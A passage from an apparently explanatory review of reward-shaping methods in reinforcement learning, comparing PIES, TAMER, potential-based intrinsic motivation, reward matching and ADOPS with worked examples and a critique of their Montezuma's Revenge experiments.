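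The effect of a permanent bias also depends on the learning rule. Q-learning evaluates the greedy policy, so a biased Q-learner that keeps trying every action can learn the right values even if the bias never fades, and only its behaviour remains distorted. In a Sarsa agent, a permanent bias would also distort Q. Bianchi, Ribeiro and Costa (2012), in *Heuristically accelerated reinforcement learning*, later proved convergence and bounded the errors in the value estimates for this whole class of methods, and extended the approach to Sarsa(λ). Behboudian and colleagues say that the earlier work did not discuss how the weight on the heuristic affects policy invariance, which is the focus of PIES.

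In TAMER, a framework that Knox and Stone developed from 2008, a person gives feedback while watching the agent. The agent fits a model to this feedback and chooses the action it predicts will get the best immediate response. A later version combines the model with the task's own reward. Knox and Stone tried several ways of doing this, including adding the predicted feedback to the reward, to the value function, or only to the scores used for choosing actions. In each, the weight on the feedback fades over time. Behboudian and colleagues report that the version that changed only action selection did best, and that it was again among the best in a follow-up study. These results independently support the main idea behind PIES and show that a fading bias on action selection was not new in 2020.

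PIES differs from TAMER mainly in that Φ estimates all the advice reward that will follow an action, not just the next piece. Behboudian and colleagues consider this more general because the agent can account for the long-term consequences of following the advice. This can help when the expert rewards only a few important actions and the agent has to learn how to reach them.

But looking ahead can also change what simple advice means. If an expert rewards every move towards the goal, an agent that considers only the next piece of advice goes straight there, while an agent that maximises the sum may move back and forth to collect more rewards. If the expert only meant "move this way", the first agent interprets the advice correctly.

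## Trimming a bonus so that the best actions stay best

A PIES agent eventually loses its advice, whether the advice was good or bad. Action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), which Forbes and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets the agent keep a shaping reward throughout training and changes the reward only where it would alter which actions are best. A worse action can keep a bonus if it is smaller than the action gap. The method's weakness is that the gap depends on the action values, which the agent is still learning.

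The formula can be applied to any shaping reward, including an expert's advice reward. Forbes and colleagues developed it for intrinsic rewards, such as bonuses for exploring unfamiliar places.

### Earlier ways of making exploration bonuses safe

An exploration bonus can distract an agent from its task. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for seeing things it couldn't predict kept watching a screen that flashed random images.

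The same group's earlier paper, *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, proposed two conversions that prevent this. The first, which shares the paper's name, gives each bonus as usual and then subtracts them all on the episode's last step, scaled up to undo the discounting. The second, a normalized version, first subtracts the average bonus from each bonus, so the final deduction averages about zero.

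In the experiments with the second conversion, generalized reward matching, the agent lost each bonus D steps after receiving it, or at the end of the episode if that came first. With D = 1, the shaping reward on most steps is the current bonus minus 1/γ times the previous one, which is look-back advice with the bonus as the potential.

Writing a bonus as a difference of potentials doesn't make it safe. Any sequence of rewards takes that form if the potential at each step is minus the discounted bonuses still to come. The protection comes from a boundary condition. If the episode ends at step N, the expected value of

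γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φ_t

must not depend on the action at step t. This expression is the total shaping reward from step t onwards, so the condition forbids an agent from gaining or losing bonus overall through its choice of action. Look-ahead advice violates it, because the total there is −Φ(s,a). Both conversions meet the condition provided that no bonus depends on later actions.

These methods worked well on small grids. In one task, the agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, with a bonus for visiting squares it had seldom visited in that episode. In the setting with the strongest distortion, an agent without the bonus had not learned the task after ten million steps. With the plain bonus, the agent converged after 6.1 million steps but then took 62 steps per episode, because loitering increased its total reward. With normalized matching and D = 10, it converged after 1.2 million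 steps and then took 38 steps per episode.

### Two conditions and a formula

Forbes and colleagues observed that the boundary condition is stricter than it needs to be. The total bonus may depend on the action if the ranking at the top survives. To state this precisely, let V_E(s) and Q_E(s,a) be the state and action values under the task's own reward (the extrinsic values), and let V_I(s) and Q_I(s,a) be the values under the shaping reward (the intrinsic values). An asterisk marks values for an agent that goes on to follow a policy that is optimal in the original task. The two conditions are:

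- V_E*(s) + V_I*(s) is the same for every policy that is optimal in the original task.
- Q_E*(s,a) + Q_I*(s,a) < V_E*(s) + V_I*(s) for every action a that is suboptimal in the original task.

The "ideal" version of ADOPS adds a correction F₂ to the shaping reward F. For a suboptimal action, where Q_E* < V_E*, the correction is

F₂ = min( 0, V_E* − Q_E* + V_I* − γV_I*(s′) − F − ε )

and for an optimal action it is

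F₂ = max( 0, V_E* − Q_E* + V_I* − γV_I*(s′) − F )

Here ε is a tiny positive number, and V_I* is the largest intrinsic return available to an agent that behaves optimally in the original task. The first formula can only lower a reward, and does so when a suboptimal action would otherwise match or beat the best one. The second can only raise a reward, and does so when one optimal action would otherwise earn less bonus than another.

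Take the state with two actions that both end the episode, one worth 1 and the other 0.8, and suppose the worse action has a bonus of 0.5. Optimal behaviour earns no bonus, so V_I* is 0, and there is no next state to consider. For the worse action, the formula gives

F₂ = min( 0, 1 − 0.8 + 0 − 0 − 0.5 − ε ) = −0.3 − ε

The correction therefore cuts the bonus from 0.5 to just under the action gap of 0.2. The worse action's shaped value is then just under 1, so the better action still has the higher value. The table shows the results for other bonuses.

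| Bonus on the better action | Bonus on the worse action | Bonuses after correction | Shaped values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 and 0.2 − ε | 1 and 1 − ε |
| 0 | 0.1 | unchanged | 1 and 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0 | unchanged | 1.5 and 0.8 |
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 and −0.3 − ε | 0.5 and 0.5 − ε |

ADOPS leaves good advice unchanged, which widens the better action's lead, whereas look-ahead advice without its correction would reverse the order. In the last row, the designer has wrongly penalized the better action. ADOPS keeps that penalty and penalizes the worse action enough that it still ranks lower.

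Unlike a state potential, trimming does not guarantee that a nearly optimal policy in the shaped task is also nearly optimal in the original. In the first row, an agent that always takes the worse action falls only ε short of the shaped optimum but loses 0.2 of the original reward. Forbes and colleagues set ε to 0.0000001 in their experiments, a difference too small for any practical learner to detect.

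### Safe rewards that no potential can produce

Their Theorem B.1 shows that the new conditions admit rewards that the earlier conversions can't produce. The proof uses a shaping reward equal to the task's own reward, which doubles every return and so leaves the best policies unchanged. If generalized reward matching could produce this reward, the total shaping reward from any step onwards wouldn't depend on the action taken at that step. But that total is the task's own return, so the agent's actions would make no difference to how well it did, which is false in any interesting task. The earlier paper had argued that reward matching covers every potential-based reward that meets the boundary condition, so the example isn't one of those rewards either.

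The example is consistent with the 1999 result that only potential differences are safe in every task, because that result also allows positive rescalings of the reward, such as doubling it.

The trimmed bonus of just under 0.2 isn't a rescaling, but it doesn't contradict the result, because it is safe only where the action gap is at least 0.2. In a task where the worse action was worth 0.9, the same bonus would make the agent prefer it. Bahrpeyma likewise notes that the theorem allows wider classes of safe rewards if the designer assumes more. ADOPS makes the extra assumption that the agent knows the gap.

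### Replacing the true values with estimates

The ideal formula requires the optimal values, and an agent that already knew them would not need shaping. The practical version replaces them with the values of the agent's current policy, V_E and Q_E. It therefore tests whether an action is worse than the current policy's average instead of whether it is worse than the best action. Two critics estimate the extrinsic and intrinsic values separately.

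Forbes and colleagues prove that when values are exact, the corrected reward preserves whether an action is better or worse than average in the original task. An agent that has reached the optimal policy therefore stays there, because no other action looks better. This part of the guarantee still holds when current values replace optimal ones.

The incentive to reach the optimal policy is much weaker. In the earlier example, the two actions are worth 1 and 0.8, and the worse one has a bonus of 0.5. If the agent takes the better action with probability p and its critics are exact, V_E is 0.8 + 0.2p and V_I is 0.5(1 − p).

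| p | Corrected bonus, better action | Corrected bonus, worse action | Shaped values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.3 and 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.35 − ε | 1.15 and 1.15 − ε |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 − ε | 1 and 1 − ε |

At p = 0.5, for example, the correction for the better action is 0.9 − 1 + 0.25 = 0.15, and for the worse action it is 0.9 − 0.8 + 0.25 − 0.5 − ε = −0.15 − ε. Wherever the correction acts, it moves an action's shaped value to the policy's current average, or to ε below it. The harmful preference for the worse action disappears, but so does the original advantage of 0.2 that would have taught an unshaped agent to prefer the better one. An agent that always takes the worse action faces an exact tie and has no reason to change. (The calculation gives the two kinds of reward equal weight, as the formula does. A learner that put more weight on the task's reward would keep some of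 its preference for the better action.)

To exclude such cases, Forbes and colleagues assume that the learning algorithm settles only on "stable" policies. A policy is unstable if changing its action in one state would produce a policy that, when the agent mixes the two, is never worse and sometimes strictly better. Always taking the worse action is unstable, since the better action ties at p = 0 and leads by ε at every higher p. They call the assumption reasonable because a competent learner that explores nearby policies should find such an improvement. In this example, however, the learner has to find an improvement of one ten-millionth of a point, so the proof depends mostly on this assumption.

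ADOPS also relies on exact critics to keep the best actions best. Forbes and colleagues argue that if the errors in the estimates are bounded, learning with ADOPS is no less convergent in the worst case than learning without it. But the sign of an estimated difference determines which of the formula's two branches applies, and a small error can flip that sign. Suppose the agent already takes the better action every time, and its critic's estimate for the worse one is 1.05 instead of 0.8. The formula then treats the worse action as an improvement and leaves its bonus of 0.5 intact. The worse action's real shaped value is 1.3, against 1 for the better action, so the agent abandons the optimal policy.

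### Needing the answer in advance

The correction works only where the critic already ranks the actions correctly. The agent could have chosen well there from the extrinsic estimates alone.

The method can still work despite this objection, because the correction needs to be right only by the end of training. Actor-critic methods often succeed even though the estimates they use to improve a policy are wrong at first. A bonus can lead the agent to rewards that it would never have found on its own, and those rewards improve the critic, which then trims the bonus more accurately.

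Exploration bonuses are a difficult case, though, because they matter most where the critic's estimates are least reliable. Suppose an agent has found an exit worth 1 but has never been down a corridor that leads to a much larger reward. Its critic values the corridor at 0, and a novelty bonus of 3 would normally send the agent there. Because the critic values the corridor 1 below the exit, ADOPS treats entering it as suboptimal and cuts the bonus to just under 1. The corridor then looks no better than the exit, even though the agent can correct the critic's estimate only by going there.

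Before the agent has found any reward, the extrinsic estimates are all close to zero and the differences between them are mostly noise. The correction removes any intrinsic advantage from an action that noise makes look worse than average, and any intrinsic disadvantage from one that noise makes look better. When the two errors are equally likely, half of the bonus's effect survives on average. The method therefore acts like a weaker and noisier bonus at this stage, which matters for interpreting the experiments.

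Bahrpeyma puts ADOPS in the highest of his five classes of guarantee, exact preservation of the optimum. He adds that the label applies only to the mathematical construction and doesn't show that a deep-learning implementation meets its conditions. In his summary, the guarantee for ADOPS depends on convergence to stable policies and on both ranking conditions holding at every step, but the ranking conditions can't hold at every step while the critics are still learning. At one point he also explains the top class as meaning that a potential-based transformation preserves the optimum, which doesn't fit ADOPS because its purpose is to go beyond such transformations.

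His survey describes another approach to exploration bonuses, published by Lidayan and colleagues in 2025, in which the potential depends on the agent's whole history. If the potential has an upper limit and only rises during training, its increments must eventually become negligible. For any tolerance, the agent's original return then eventually comes within that tolerance of the best possible and stays there. This guarantee is formally weaker than preserving the optimum exactly, but it limits the loss of original reward, which a margin of ε in the shaped task does not.

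### Montezuma's Revenge

Forbes and colleagues tested ADOPS on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are so rare that agents seldom score consistently without an exploration bonus. Their baseline was random network distillation (RND), which trains one neural network to predict the output of a fixed network with random weights. RND gives the agent a larger bonus when the prediction is poor, as it tends to be in unfamiliar places. In this game, RND is also known to make agents seek danger once little easy novelty is left, which researchers call "dancing with skulls".

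All the agents learned with PPO on 32 parallel copies of the game. Forbes and colleagues divided the rewards by 1,000 instead of clipping each one to between −1 and 1, as many Atari experiments do. Clipping would make rewards of 1,000 and 2,000 identical, which could change the best policy. Each run trained for about 30,000 rounds of updates and took around 30 hours.

Besides plain ADOPS, they tested a variant called ADOPES. It multiplies the correction F₂ by a weight that rises from 0 to 1 during training, so that the agent gets the full bonus while its critics are still poor. They also ran ADOPES with the bonus halved. They plotted the scores as learning curves and gave p-values for some of the differences.

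| Method | Runs | Average score compared with RND |
|---|---|---|
| Potential-based intrinsic motivation, two versions | 1 each | never scored |
| Reward matching with D = 1, normalized | 10 | lower (p = 0.009) |
| Reward matching with D = 1, not normalized | 10 | lower (p = 0.031) |
| PIES, modified | 20 | lower (p = 0.059) |
| ADOPS | 20 | higher, no p-value given |
| ADOPES | 20 | higher (p = 0.038) |
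| ADOPES with half the bonus | 20 | higher, no p-value given |

All three versions of ADOPS also beat PIES, with p-values below 0.0001.

Potential-based intrinsic motivation failed because the episodes were long. It makes every deduction at the last step, dividing by the discount so that the amounts cancel. An episode could last 4,500 steps, and the intrinsic discount factor was 0.99, so a bonus from the first step would grow by a factor of more than 10¹⁹ before it was deducted. Forbes and colleagues observed penalties of that size, and the agents responded by standing still for the rest of training. On the earlier grid, where episodes lasted at most 640 steps, the same discount would have multiplied a bonus by about 620.

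Reward matching avoids this if the delay is short, and in single runs with a range of delays, shorter ones did better. But according to the earlier paper, when the deduction comes one step after the bonus, the agent can quickly learn that the bonus is worthless. The general explanation in the 2025 paper is similar, namely that a conversion that makes the total bonus independent of the agent's actions throws away much of the information in it.

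PIES lost its early gains as its weight approached zero halfway through training. Forbes and colleagues conclude that it can preserve the optimal policy or make use of the bonus, but can't easily do both. However, they tested a modified version that put the fading bonus in the reward instead of in action selection, and they tried only one schedule. The result is therefore better evidence about fading an exploration bonus in this game than about PIES as Behboudian and colleagues designed it.

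The comparison with RND matters most because it tests whether protecting the optimum improved on an ordinary bonus. The evidence that it did is weak. Only ADOPES has a reported significant advantage over RND, and it was one of three variants compared. If none of the three truly differed from RND, the probability that at least one would appear to differ this much by chance could be as high as 11%.

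It is also unclear whether ADOPES won because it protected the best actions. In the example with values 1 and 0.8, the ideal correction is −0.3, so with weight w the worse action's shaped value is 1.3 − 0.3w. This stays above 1 until w is practically 1. The partial correction therefore reduces the incentive to take the worse action throughout training but fixes the ranking only at full weight.

A weaker bonus could explain much of the improvement. Forbes and colleagues attribute the early success of PIES to its falling weight, which suggests that the standard bonus was too large, and ADOPES with half the bonus learned faster than their other agents. ADOPS and ADOPES also weaken the bonus in practice. Forbes and colleagues did not test plain RND with half the bonus and no correction. If it matched ADOPES, the gain would have come from better tuning. If ADOPES still did better at several bonus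 sizes, that would be good evidence that the correction itself helps.
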